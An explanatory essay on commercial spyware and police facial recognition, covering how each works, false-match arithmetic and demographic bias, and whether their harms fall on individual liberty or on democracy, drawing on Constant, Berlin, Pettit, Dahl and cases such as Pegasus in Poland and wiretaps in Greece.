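# Spyware and Facial Recognition: Harms to Individual Liberty and Harms to Democracy

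## What the two tools do, and the two kinds of harm

Commercial spyware is software for secretly taking over a phone and reading what is on it. Private firms sell it, mainly to governments. Facial recognition software turns the image of a face into numbers and compares them with stored faces, either to verify a person's claimed identity or to find out who the person is. Police forces and intelligence services use both tools and defend them as necessary against terrorism and serious crime. Private companies also use facial recognition in shops, at airports and to unlock phones.

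Harm to individual liberty and harm to democracy can occur separately, though critics tend to group them when they call either tool a threat to "freedom and democracy". A person can lose all privacy to a hacker while elections, newspapers and protests carry on as before, and somebody can wreck an election without looking into anyone's private life. Telling which harm has occurred in a given case requires knowing what each tool does. Spyware collects a lot of information about a few people, while facial recognition collects a little about everyone who walks past the camera.

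### How commercial spyware works

The operator, usually a police or intelligence agency that has bought a licence, has to get the spyware onto the target's phone. Some attacks require the owner to make a mistake, typically tapping a link in a message. Others, called zero-click attacks, use a flaw in the phone to install the spyware without the owner doing or noticing anything.

Once spyware is installed, the operator has at least as much access to the phone as its owner. *The Dangers*, by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, lists communications, files, photographs, browsing history, location, and medical and financial information among the data exposed. Operators can also switch on the camera and microphone to watch and listen to the room the phone is in. Encrypted messaging apps offer little protection, because encryption protects messages as they travel between phones and spyware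 reads them on the phone itself. Spyware also intrudes on people other than the target, since a phone holds what they have written to its owner.

Highly invasive spyware leaves little or no trace that an owner could notice, according to Amnesty International's *What are the Apple threat notifications?*. Victims mostly find out when a specialist examines the phone for remnants of the infection or when the phone's maker warns them. Apple has sent such warnings, called threat notifications, to users in more than 150 countries since 2021. Apple says the attacks cost millions of dollars and target a very small number of people, often journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats.

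The number of people warned is hard to interpret. Apple sent a round of notifications to people in 92 countries in April 2024 and another to people in 110 countries in August 2026. In *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026), from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, senior researcher John Scott-Railton called the scale and spread of public posts about the August round "pretty unprecedented." This may well reflect more hacking, but Apple also began in 2026 to show the alert directly on the iPhone, including its lock screen, and a more visible warning will produce more posts even if the number of attacks stays the same.

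A notification means that Apple believes somebody tried to infect the phone, and Amnesty International says only forensic analysis can confirm whether they succeeded. When its Security Lab and other civil society groups examined the phones of people Apple had warned, they found spyware in many cases, and they have confirmed infections in India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia, among other countries. Apple keeps the triggers for its warnings secret so that attackers cannot adapt to them, and it does not attribute the attacks to anyone.

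An investigator can be certain that somebody hacked a phone and still have to work out who did it from the target's identity, the timing and any evidence of which governments bought the spyware. Proof of the infection is most of what a complaint about one person's privacy needs. A claim that the hack damaged an election needs much more evidence, including who held the material taken from the phone and what they did with it.

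### How facial recognition works

When a woman walks past a police camera that uses facial recognition, the software finds her face in the image and isolates it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of two different people give dissimilar ones. The system compares her template with the stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches the threshold the operator has set, the system raises an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop her.

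Developers of facial recognition algorithms choose their own scales for scoring how similar two faces are, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the tests that most vendors quote, explains in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that these scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.64 therefore does not mean there is a 64% chance that the two faces belong to one person. Because scales differ, a threshold is meaningful only for a particular algorithm, and often only for a particular version of it.

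Raising the threshold makes the system flag fewer strangers but miss more of the people it is looking for, and lowering it does the opposite. Small adjustments matter. In a British test of NEC's NeoFace software, the trade publication ID Tech reported, the system produced one false positive at a threshold of 0.62 and none at 0.64, where the default was 0.60. The test doesn't support ID Tech's conclusion that the higher setting completely eliminates the possibility of demographic bias, because a test with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate, and a police force that scans millions of faces will scan far more than any test includes.

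A phone that unlocks for its owner and a passport gate both make a one-to-one comparison, checking one face against one stored face. A one-to-many search, the use that worries civil liberties groups, compares a face with a whole collection to find possible matches. It is also technically harder, because when the person is not in the collection, the algorithm has to give every entry a low score, and each entry is another chance for error.

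The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested three forms of one-to-many search for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In live facial recognition, the system compares each passing face with a watchlist of stored faces. In retrospective use, officers start from an image, such as a still from a security camera, and search an archive after the event. In operator-initiated use, an officer photographs somebody and runs a search on the spot.

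Retrospective searches often work without any threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, however poor the resemblance. If the person in the picture is not in the archive, all eight are wrong, so NIST puts the false positive rate of such a search at 100%. Avoiding a false match then depends on the human reviewer, who has to rule out eight innocent people. This is a normal way for police to work, and it may be perfectly good for a detective with time and other evidence, but it is poorly suited to the street, where an officer has only seconds to decide.

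### What a small error rate does in a crowd

Suppose a live facial recognition camera scans 20,000 people in a day, 10 of whom are on the watchlist. If the system detects 90% of those 10, it raises 9 true alerts. If it also wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 of the other 19,990 people to someone on the list, it raises about 20 false alerts. Fewer than a third of the roughly 29 alerts are then correct, even though the system handled 99.9% of the unlisted people correctly. If the false match rate falls to 1 in 10,000, there are about 2 false alerts and still 9 true ones.

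| Unlisted passers-by wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 9 | 60 | 13% |

(The table holds detection at 90% throughout. In reality a looser threshold would catch slightly more of the ten.)

The result is so lopsided because almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist. NIST contrasts this with boarding an aircraft, where nearly everyone at the gate is a booked passenger, impostors are rare, and the airline bears most of the consequences of a false positive. At a stadium with a watchlist, tens of thousands of people pass through in a day, and false positives affect bystanders.

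Comparing the example's rates with those from real tests requires distinguishing two measures with similar names. The rate in the example counts errors per passer-by. Testers call this the false positive identification rate, and the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* defines it as the chance that the system identifies someone in the video who is not on the watchlist. NIST uses "false match rate" only for the comparison of a single pair of photographs, and that rate is always far smaller.

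The chance that an unlisted passer-by triggers a false alert is roughly the false match rate per pair multiplied by the number of faces on the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives NIST's default setting in its one-to-one test as one false match in a million pairs. With a watchlist of 1,000 faces, that rate becomes 1 in 1,000 per passer-by, which gives the 20 false alerts in the example. The British evaluation of the Corsight software used watchlists of up to 180,000 faces. At one in a million per pair, a list that long would flag about one unlisted passer-by in six, so a force that wants a long watchlist needs a much stricter setting and will miss more people who are on it. The rule assumes that the comparisons are independent. Some algorithms adjust their scores to the collection they are searching, and their false positive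 rate can stay flat as the collection grows.

In its one-to-many tests, NIST generally fixes the false positive rate and then counts how many people the algorithm misses. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's account of the 2023 results, describes one such test that caps false positives at 0.3% of searches (the bottom row of the table). ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in 2024 an NEC algorithm missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, with the false positive rate set at 1 in 1,000. Accuracy has improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August 2026 that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest round, including searches of a gallery of 12 million people, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

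The example therefore does not exaggerate false matches, since its false match rates are at least as strict as the settings in these tests. Its detection rate of 90% is deliberately far below what the best algorithms achieve, because visa photographs show people facing a good camera in good light, while people in the street are often looking at their phones. Critics have faulted NIST for testing on images that are too clean. NIST concedes that it lacks images for every kind of bad photograph and that poor ones increase misses. But it disputes that high error rates require poor images, because many false positives occur, unevenly, even on excellent portraits.

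False match rates vary widely between groups. At one setting of one algorithm, NIST found that photographs of two different Nigerian women over 65 matched about once in 72 comparisons, while photographs of two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 matched about once in 16,000. The nominal rate was about 1 in 33,000. In NIST's one-to-many test, the threshold was set to give 2 false positives per 1,000 searches of Eastern European women. The rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher in the worst example NIST highlights and within three times that figure in the best. East Asian women were also the largest group in the gallery, which explains part of the gap but far from all of it. A system normally uses one threshold for everyone because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the picture.

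A simplified NIST calculation shows how this affects a search. The gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the algorithm wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million. Searching for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery produces about 200 false positives among the women and 8 among the men, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

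Real systems show gaps of this kind too. Trained operators in police forces across the UK use facial recognition to search the Police National Database, and the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* describes a test of the algorithm they use. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives its false positive rates as 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. These figures are for retrospective searches and should not be applied to a live camera with a different algorithm and threshold. They show that a single average can hide a hundredfold difference between groups in how often people are wrongly picked out.

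### The two kinds of harm

Neither "anti-liberty" nor "anti-democratic" has a settled technical meaning, and organisations concerned with both draw the line between them in different places. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, uses the single heading "democratic freedoms" for both the civil and political liberties that democracies protect and stable, functioning democratic institutions. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel gives privacy its own heading and groups infringements of other freedoms with the restriction of "democratic space". Speech and assembly are hard to sort because they are freedoms of the individual who wants to speak or march and also the means by which a public forms its views.

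A liberty harm is harm to a person's privacy, autonomy or security from arbitrary power, regardless of who governs. A democratic harm is damage to the process of collective self-government, including elections, opposition, a free press, protest and oversight.

The words "whoever governs" are there because a liberty harm does not require a dictator, or even a government. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in its stores. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which said the system had generated thousands of false positives, banned the company from using such systems for five years. A shopper whom a pharmacy wrongly marks as a thief has suffered a liberty harm. Democratic harm can also occur under an elected government. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues this partly from the case of Flock Safety. Many separate customers operate the company's licence-plate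 cameras, which spreads responsibility for the surveillance so widely that accountability weakens, even without a coup or change of regime.

Since a use of either tool can cause one harm, both or neither, there are four possibilities.

| | Damages collective self-government | Leaves collective self-government intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms someone's liberty** | An agency hacks the phone of an opposition campaign manager | An official hacks the phone of a private citizen |
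| **Harms no one's liberty** | Someone sends voters messages with a false polling place | Police search a suspect's phone under a warrant, and a court reviews the search |

Spying on an opposition campaign manager clearly causes both kinds of harm. The manager loses privacy, as any victim does, and a governing party that can read the opposition's plans has an unfair advantage. Krzysztof Brejza's phone was infected with the spyware Pegasus while he was running the Polish opposition's parliamentary campaign.

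An official might spy on a private citizen, such as a former partner or someone who owes money to the official's brother. This is a grave wrong, but it does not affect the election. The harm stays private only while such cases are isolated. If officials do this often and people know about it, some will stop saying things on the phone that they have every right to say. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech, reading, meeting or protest because they think they may be watched. It is the main way that many private wrongs might together harm democracy.

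The false polling-place message involves neither spyware nor facial recognition, but it is in the table because it isolates the democratic harm. The sender has no interest in any particular voter and sends the message for its effect on the count. One could object that a lie that costs a woman her vote interferes with her autonomy, and so belongs in the other row. The objection has some merit, and if it is right, purely democratic harms are rarer than they seem.

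The lawful search is the most disputed entry in the table. On one common view, the police harm the suspect by reading their private messages, even though the harm is justified. Others hold that the kind of liberty worth protecting is security from arbitrary power, and that a search is not arbitrary if a judge authorised it and a court can overturn it. On that view, the suspect has lost something but has not been wronged. The table follows the second view only to include a fourth example.

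The kind of harm depends on whom a tool is used against, not on the tool itself. Hacking appears in two of the four cells because it can harm liberty or democracy, depending on whose phone is hacked. Facial recognition can also cause both kinds of harm. A false match that gets a shopper stopped in the street harms liberty, while a watchlist of protest organisers harms both liberty and democracy, even if the software never makes a mistake.

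### Three questions for sorting a case

Real cases arrive with less tidy descriptions, and three questions help to place them.

The two kinds of harm differ in who bears them. The hack of a private citizen affects an identifiable group: the citizen and everyone whose messages were on the phone. The false polling-place messages affect every voter, including those who never received one and those who voted for the winner, because the result binds them all. Harm to many individuals does not by itself amount to harm to self-government. If live facial recognition wrongly flags 20 people a day for a year, it harms about 7,300 people individually, but whether it also harms the process of self-government depends on who they were and on what other people did when they heard about it.

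One way to tell the two harms apart is to ask whether compensating the victim would repair the harm. If the state apologises to the hacked citizen, deletes the material and pays generously, it may not restore what was lost, but it has compensated the person it wronged about as fully as anyone can. Paying the campaign manager the same sum would not undo the opposition's election loss. If compensation settles the matter, the harm was to liberty alone. If it doesn't, the harm may be democratic, or it may be a liberty harm that money cannot repair, as when a misidentified man has spent a year in prison.

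Harms to liberty remain even if a majority approves the tool, because a vote does not make a hacked phone any more private. Majority approval can remove some harms to democracy. If the complaint is that a police force bought cameras without telling anyone, an open debate and a vote resolve it. But spying on the opposition harms democracy even with majority approval, because the majority is protecting itself from the people who might replace it and damaging the means by which the next majority could form.

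If a city council debates live facial recognition in public, hears the objections and votes for it by a wide margin, the complaint about secrecy no longer applies. But on the example's figures, the cameras will still produce about 20 false matches for every 20,000 people who walk past. Those 20 people could fairly object that they never agreed to be stopped, however wide the margin.

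## The view that the harm is to individual liberty

The council's vote did not answer the complaint of the 20 people its cameras wrongly flag. One school of thought sees that complaint as the main objection to both tools. On this view, the tools intrude on a part of life that should be off limits, and it matters little whether a dictator or a majority authorized the intrusion. People who hold this view can accept that surveillance can also damage elections or the press, but they think the harm to the person comes first and is enough to condemn a use of either tool even when politics is unaffected.

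### Who governs, and how far government may reach

The view owes much to *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, a lecture that the Swiss-French writer and politician Benjamin Constant gave in 1819. Constant argued that citizens of the ancient republics understood liberty as a share in collective power. They met in the public square to vote on laws, decide on war and call magistrates to account, but in private the same citizen was "constrained, watched and repressed in all his movements." Roman censors inspected family life, and a young Spartan could not freely visit his new wife. Modern people, by contrast, understand liberty as protection from arbitrary arrest and the right to hold opinions, choose a trade, meet whom they like, and come and go without explaining themselves to anyone. Constant also included some influence over the government in modern liberty, but he listed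 it last.

He thought the change came largely from the size of modern states. An ordinary Roman's vote had real influence, and the pleasure of using it made up for a good deal of subjection in private life. In a large country a single vote has almost no noticeable effect, so a citizen who trades private independence for a share in power gives up more than the Roman did and gets less in return. The same reasoning applies to a referendum on police cameras. In a city of 400,000 voters, each resident has one 400,000th of the decision, but the cameras scan her face every time she walks past.

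Isaiah Berlin drew the distinction more sharply in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969). Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference by others. Positive liberty is being one's own master, which in politics becomes the wish to govern oneself. The question "How far does government interfere with me?" is logically separate from "Who governs me?" A democracy may take away many of its citizens' liberties, and a "liberal-minded despot" may leave his subjects a great deal of personal freedom.

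A city can therefore vote by a wide margin to put facial recognition on every high street, while an unelected ruler elsewhere never buys spyware. The city's people govern themselves but have less privacy than the ruler's subjects. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin described the view of someone who cares only about self-government: provided the people in charge are my own, "I don't mind how much of my life is pried into."

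Berlin also took from Constant the argument that people who consent to losing their liberty have still lost it, even when everybody consents. A man who sells himself into slavery is still a slave. The comparison is less convincing for a traveller who agrees to a face scan to get through the airport faster, because she has made an ordinary choice and few would call her oppressed. It works much better against consent that a majority gives on other people's behalf, because the cameras scan residents who voted against them just as often as everyone else.

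On this view, some cameras may still be justified. Berlin thought that people would always have to argue about where the boundary of private life lies, and that liberty sometimes has to give way to security or justice. He insisted only that they describe the exchange honestly. A council that accepts less privacy in return for fewer robberies may have made a good bargain, but it should not claim to have made anyone's private life freer.

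Supporters of the cameras can answer that a robber interferes with people too. If a camera finds the man who has been stalking a woman, she can leave her house again, which is a gain in liberty by Berlin's definition. Berlin accepted that some people's freedom must sometimes be limited to secure the freedom of others. Sarah Thomas, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, doubts that there is always a trade-off between privacy and security, because people who lose their privacy become less secure against anyone who gets hold of the information. Spyware is an example, since an agency that relies on a flaw in a phone has a reason to want it left unrepaired, and everyone with the same model has the same flaw. A defender of liberty can therefore support or oppose a particular use, depending on how common robbery, stalking and leaks are.

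The two questions are also separate only in logic. The subjects of Berlin's liberal despot have private lives only as long as the despot allows it. Constant called individual liberty the true modern liberty and political liberty its guarantee. He warned that people absorbed in their private affairs would give up their share of power too easily, and he wanted them to keep their representatives under "active and constant surveillance."

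### What the person under surveillance loses

"Privacy" is a poor name for everything at stake. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, the American law professor Daniel Solove (2005) complained that the word is too vague to guide courts and lawmakers, and that vague appeals to it lose out to interests that people can state concretely. *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, a critique of his approach in the *Columbia Law Review*, recounts that he thought every attempt to find the essence of privacy took in too much or too little. He instead listed the problems that people complain of. Time's *What Is 'Privacy'* gives all sixteen, under four headings: collecting information, processing it, spreading it, and invading someone's life or decisions.

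Several of the sixteen fit spyware and facial recognition closely. Aggregation means combining scattered facts about a person, and secondary use means using information for a purpose other than the one it was gathered for. cyberwar.nl's *A Taxonomy of Privacy (Solove, 2005)* explains disclosure as revealing true information that changes how others judge a person, and exposure as revealing someone's nudity, grief or bodily functions. A spyware operator who switches on a phone's camera in a bedroom can do both.

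| What the person loses | Nearest of Solove's categories | Example with spyware | Example with facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from observation | Surveillance | An operator listens to a family dinner through the microphone | A camera identifies a woman on her way into a clinic |
| Control over information | Aggregation, identification, secondary use | An agency combines a man's messages, bank records and location | A company links a shopper's visits to several stores |
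| Safety from blackmail | Disclosure, exposure, blackmail | An official threatens to publish intimate photographs | An employee with access to the records threatens to reveal the clinic visit |
| Safety from selective enforcement | Secondary use | An official searches the phone of someone he dislikes until he finds an offence | Police check one neighbourhood, and no other, for unpaid fines |
| Safety from wrongful arrest | None | Police take a joke in a message for a plan | Police arrest a man after a false match |

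Wrongful arrest does not fit well in the taxonomy, because the police may have learned almost nothing about the man they arrested. He has lost the liberty that Constant listed first, and he would also have lost it if a witness had mistakenly picked him out of a line-up.

Better software affects this loss differently from the others. Greater accuracy makes false matches, and so wrongful arrests, rarer, but it also makes it harder for the woman to visit the clinic unobserved. A system that never made a mistake would lead to no wrongful arrests by false match, yet it could follow everyone. Vendors who respond to complaints about surveillance by quoting their error rates therefore don't address the complaint.

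People in the street are already in public view, but Kaplan (2023) argues in *To be a face in the crowd* that they still have obscurity to lose. Other pedestrians may see a woman go into a clinic, but most of them do not know who she is. Facial recognition can identify her, and a network of cameras can combine sightings of her into a profile of her habits and temperament. Somebody could then use the profile to manipulate her, or an employer, landlord or insurer could use it to turn her down.

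Kaplan also argues that collecting the data can be wrong even if nobody misuses it, because collection exposes people to a risk. Imposing that risk is just only if it serves a good purpose, no smaller risk would serve that purpose, and the benefit is proportionate. The argument is strongest against systems that keep what they record. Kaplan thinks a warrant naming one suspect would not limit the risk to that person, because accuracy depends on the number and diversity of the faces in the database. But developers train the network beforehand on other photographs, and a live search needs only the watchlist. A camera that deletes every unmatched face within seconds can scan everyone without building profiles of them.

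Accepting Solove's list does not commit anyone to the liberty view, and he does not hold that view in its pure form. *A Privacy Taxonomy by Daniel Solove* (Offline Report, 2018) quotes him as holding that privacy protects the individual for the sake of society, and that nobody should weigh it as one person's right against the greater social good. This matters in practice, because if a court weighs one woman's wish for privacy against the safety of a whole city, she will nearly always lose. Defenders of the liberty view who borrow his categories need another way to prevent this, and they usually appeal to a right that the city's convenience cannot override.

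### Power that nobody has used

The camera deletes unmatched faces, but the police could change its settings tomorrow and start keeping those faces. An intelligence agency that has bought a spyware licence could infect the phone of a woman it has so far had no interest in. Whether she has already lost any freedom depends on what freedom is.

If freedom is the absence of interference, a person whom the state watches but does not stop from doing anything has lost no freedom. According to Democratic Audit's *Justifications for the Investigatory Powers Bill*, the case for a new surveillance law in Britain rested on this understanding of freedom.

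Philosophical republicans disagree. They take their idea of freedom from ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave, and a slave with a kind master was still a slave. Philip Pettit states the current form of the theory in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). Interfering with a choice means removing an option, replacing it with another (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Dominating someone means having the power to interfere more or less at will, even if one never does. In Pettit's example, an employer could sack a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to, so the worker can speak as he wishes only because the employer lets him.

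For Pettit, a power dominates a person only if it affects basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs or communicating with others. People need only enough security to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and trivial penalties don't matter. Whether a power is arbitrary is, in his view, a matter of fact. It is arbitrary if nobody can check it, however good the holder's intentions.

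The historian Quentin Skinner, who shares Pettit's view of freedom, applied it to surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American and British intelligence, in an addition to an interview with Richard Marshall. He said it is bad enough if someone reads people's emails without their knowledge, but people are also less free because someone has the power to read them. An agency's promise to use that power only for the common good does not help, because people still depend on its goodwill. In a later interview, Biały's *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian in the Digital Age*, he said that people in this position act partly by permission of a master who has decided not to stop them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum makes the same case against bulk data collection. She rejects the idea that collecting the data is harmless until somebody searches it, as Schneier (2016)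 reports in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*.

This view fits spyware well because its victims rarely know they are targets. According to Pettit, someone who learns only afterwards that she was in another's power was unfree all along. The holder of the power must know about it, but an agency that has paid for a spyware licence plainly does.

Pettit contrasts his account with that of the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the worse evil is subordination, or standing below another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit reads him, subordination exists only between individual people in a real relationship, and only if the weaker party registers the other's power in some way. On this reading, a woman whose phone a foreign agency has secretly infected would not be subordinate to anyone for that reason. Kolodny may be right about bosses and aristocrats, but his account explains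 much less of what is wrong in her case. He does allow that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself.

The liberal idea of freedom gives a stronger case against spyware than Horňanová (2024) allows in *How to be free when the state is watching*, at least once the spyware has been installed. The paper compares the liberal and republican ideas of freedom and concludes that the republican one gives a stronger case against mass surveillance, because liberals have to wait for bad consequences before they can object. But suppose a woman writes to her sister about an illness, believing that nobody else will read the message. If an operator is reading it, she did not have the option she thought she was choosing, which was to tell only her sister. The operator has removed that option and misled her about the ones that remain, which is interference even if he never uses what he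 learns. Horňanová's account of the liberal position also supports this view, since it draws on the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who argued that friendship and love depend on choosing whom to confide in.

The two theories therefore differ on the phone that an agency could hack but has not. Here the republican claim is harder to defend. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* traces one objection to the eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley, who thought that people who worry about domination confuse freedom with the security of that freedom. A house without a lock is easy to burgle, but that does not mean it has been burgled. On this view the woman is still free but at risk, and the risk grows with the chance that the agency will target her.

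The two sides disagree about a case in which the risk of misuse is close to zero. In this case, the agency head is so scrupulous that he will certainly never misuse the spyware, but no court or parliament can control him. Paley's followers would find nothing wrong with the woman's position, whereas Pettit would say that she has her privacy only because the agency head permits it. The example is artificial, since agency heads retire and their successors inherit the licence. In any realistic case both sides would want someone to have control over him, Paley's followers to protect the woman from a future harm and republicans to end a harm that she is already suffering.

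Republicans can also accept a police search under a warrant, because officers cannot carry it out at will. Skinner would allow some surveillance if people knew in advance what the state watches and why, and if the watchers answered to parliament as well as to ministers. These safeguards are hard to apply to secret hacking, because a person cannot challenge a search she does not know about. *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* concludes more generally that surveillance has outgrown the institutions on which republicans traditionally rely.

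The republican version also changes the argument about majorities. For Constant and Berlin, the council's vote for cameras does nothing to restore the liberty of the residents who lost. For a republican, the outvoted residents are at the mercy of the police and of the majority behind them unless the council also set limits that a resident can enforce. The cameras still scan them even with those limits. On this view, freedom depends partly on working courts and parliaments, which brings republicans close to those who class the harm as democratic because it damages the conditions of self-government.

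### The editor and the neighbour

On the liberty view, surveillance can harm people whether or not they matter to politics. Kaplan mentions a Swedish school district that was fined for using facial recognition to take attendance. The pupils were too young to vote and were not organising anything, and it would be a stretch to say that the roll call damaged Swedish democracy. The complaint on their behalf is that the school had no right to scan their faces.

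People can make the same complaint under any form of government. Kaplan lists police trials of facial recognition in London, South Wales, Detroit and Orlando, and reports that the technology was credited with more than 300 arrests in one year in Dubai. Dubai has a hereditary ruler, so the cameras there cannot undermine a fair election for his office. But someone arrested by mistake in Dubai still suffers the same wrong as someone arrested by mistake in Detroit.

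Critics of the view object to this breadth. Suppose an agency hacks two phones and reads everything on both. One belongs to a newspaper editor who is investigating a minister. The other belongs to a retired plumber whom an agency official suspects of having an affair with the official's wife. If the harm is to liberty, both men have suffered the same kind of harm, and the critics think this misses most of what was wrong with hacking the editor.

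A defender of this view can point out that hacking the editor's phone also takes some privacy from everyone whose messages are on it, and some of those people may be sources who will lose their jobs. Hacking the editor may well do more harm to individual liberty, then, than hacking the plumber. But this is a difference of degree, and hacking the plumber would be worse if the plumber had more contacts or more embarrassing ones.

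The better reply is that rights are most valuable when they do not depend on the holder's importance. If editors had a stronger right than plumbers, someone would have to decide who counts as an editor, and that would often be the government that wants to read the phones. People can also become important without warning. The plumber might stand for the council next year, or film a police officer beating someone, and by then the agency would already have his messages. He also needs the rule more than the editor does, because the editor has lawyers, colleagues who will publish the story, and a fair chance of persuading a group like Citizen Lab to examine the phone. Pettit's test supports the same conclusion, since the plumber should be able to look the official in the eye as easily as the editor can.

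These are good reasons for giving both men the same right, but they don't show that the two hacks did the same damage. A fire code protects a warehouse and the town's only hospital alike, but losing the hospital would be worse. If the editor's sources stop calling, the story about the minister never appears. The people who would have read it lose something, even though most of them will never know about the story and nobody has looked at their messages or stopped them in the street.

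## The view that the harm is to democracy

Readers who never see the editor's story will know less about the minister when they vote. Some critics of spyware and facial recognition think this is the worst damage the tools do, because it affects everyone who lives under the government, including people the government never watches.

At a hearing in October 2022, the European Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware gave one panel to fundamental rights and another to democracy and elections, where Krzysztof Brejza spoke (European Parliament, 2022). The inquiry later accepted that spyware may be necessary and proportionate against serious threats to national security, but concluded that its political abuse "directly undermines fundamental rights and democracy" (European Parliament, 2023). To explain how such abuse undermines democracy, beyond violating rights, one needs an account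 of what democracy requires.

### Dahl's five conditions

In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) imagined several hundred people who form an association and agree that they are all equally qualified to take part in its decisions. He identified five conditions that the association's rules would have to meet to treat them as equals.

- **Effective participation:** before the association adopts a policy, all members have equal and effective opportunities to tell the others what they think it should be.
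- **Equal votes:** every member has an equal and effective opportunity to vote, and all votes count the same.
- **Enlightened understanding:** within reasonable limits of time, every member can learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences.
- **Control of the agenda:** the members alone decide what they will decide, so no policy is ever closed to change.
- **Inclusion:** all, or nearly all, adult permanent residents have these rights.

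Dahl defends the agenda condition by showing how people can rig a process without interfering with the vote. Suppose the association's richest members let everyone speak, learn and vote, but only on proposals from a committee that they control. Every ballot would be fair, but the rich could keep any proposal they opposed from reaching one.

A country also needs lasting institutions to meet these conditions. Dahl lists six, including free elections, free expression, independent sources of information and independent associations such as opposition parties. The last three each support participation, understanding and control of the agenda, so damage to a newspaper or a party weakens several conditions at once.

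| Dahl's condition | How spyware can break it | How facial recognition can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective participation | An official uses a union leader's private messages to frighten her into silence | Police identify the organisers of a march and detain them the night before |
| Equal votes | Hardly at all, since reading a phone does not change the count | Cameras at some polling stations frighten voters away |
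| Enlightened understanding | An agency finds a reporter's source, and other sources stop talking | A camera identifies officials who visit a newspaper's office |
| Control of the agenda | A government reads the opposition's plans and blocks a proposal before it becomes public | People stay away from the protests that would have forced an issue into parliament |
| Inclusion | An agency hacks the leaders of one minority until they leave politics | Police scan only one minority's neighbourhoods, and its members stop going to meetings |

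Spyware and facial recognition do most of their damage in the months before an election and threaten the vote count least. Observers who watch only the polling stations and ballot boxes would probably miss that damage.

### Four routes to the damage

Spyware harms democracy most directly by revealing an opponent's plans. An agency could infect the phone of an opposition campaign manager, which holds the campaign's schedule, private polling, the names of wavering donors and the attack planned for the final week. If somebody at the agency passes this to the governing party, the party can answer the attack before the opposition launches it and call the donors first. The governing party then looks well prepared and the opposition looks clumsy, and voters judge them accordingly.

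The hardest thing to prove is that an agency passed information to the governing party, because it can do so in a conversation. *Digital Repression* (Ogden and Hagen, 2023) recounts that in Greece the intelligence service and the prosecutor who oversaw it authorised a wiretap on Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the opposition party Pasok. The head of the service and a senior aide to the prime minister resigned. The prime minister denied the wider accusations of state-sanctioned spying that followed. The wiretap is alarming even if the recordings never left the service, because whoever held them could have used them against Androulakis's party. But it affected the competition between the parties only if someone did use them.

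An agency can also collect material to discredit a rival. In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), the American legal scholar Neil Richards gives the example of Martin Luther King. The FBI tapped King's home telephone from October 1963 until mid-1965 and has acknowledged hiding microphones in his hotel rooms on 16 occasions. It wanted evidence about the private lives of King and his advisers that it could use to "completely discredit" them. Spyware would have let it listen without entering the hotels. A spyware operator who has a politician's real messages can also alter one before leaking it, and the genuine details around the forgery make it easier to believe. The politician can then refute it only by publishing the rest of the conversation.

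A leak that truthfully reports a candidate's bribes can help voters, but it may also leave them with a worse understanding of their choice. Whoever controls the spyware chooses which candidates to expose, and the governing party's own bribes stay secret. Blackmail is worse for voters, because the candidate withdraws "for family reasons" and they never learn that the candidate was forced out. Richards notes that most formerly communist countries in Eastern Europe restricted access to the old secret police files mainly to prevent the blackmail of candidates.

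Surveillance of journalists can harm democracy by deterring their sources, even when the journalists themselves are not harmed. An agency might read a reporter's phone and identify an official who has been talking to her. If the ministry then dismisses him on a pretext, colleagues who guess the reason may stop returning her calls. Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek financial journalist, was under surveillance by the intelligence service in the summer of 2020 and only found out in March 2022, when Citizen Lab told him. Sources who spoke to him in between had no reason to be careful. The damage to democracy grows when such surveillance becomes known, because sources who never met Koukakis then have reason to wonder whether the reporters they talk to are also being watched.

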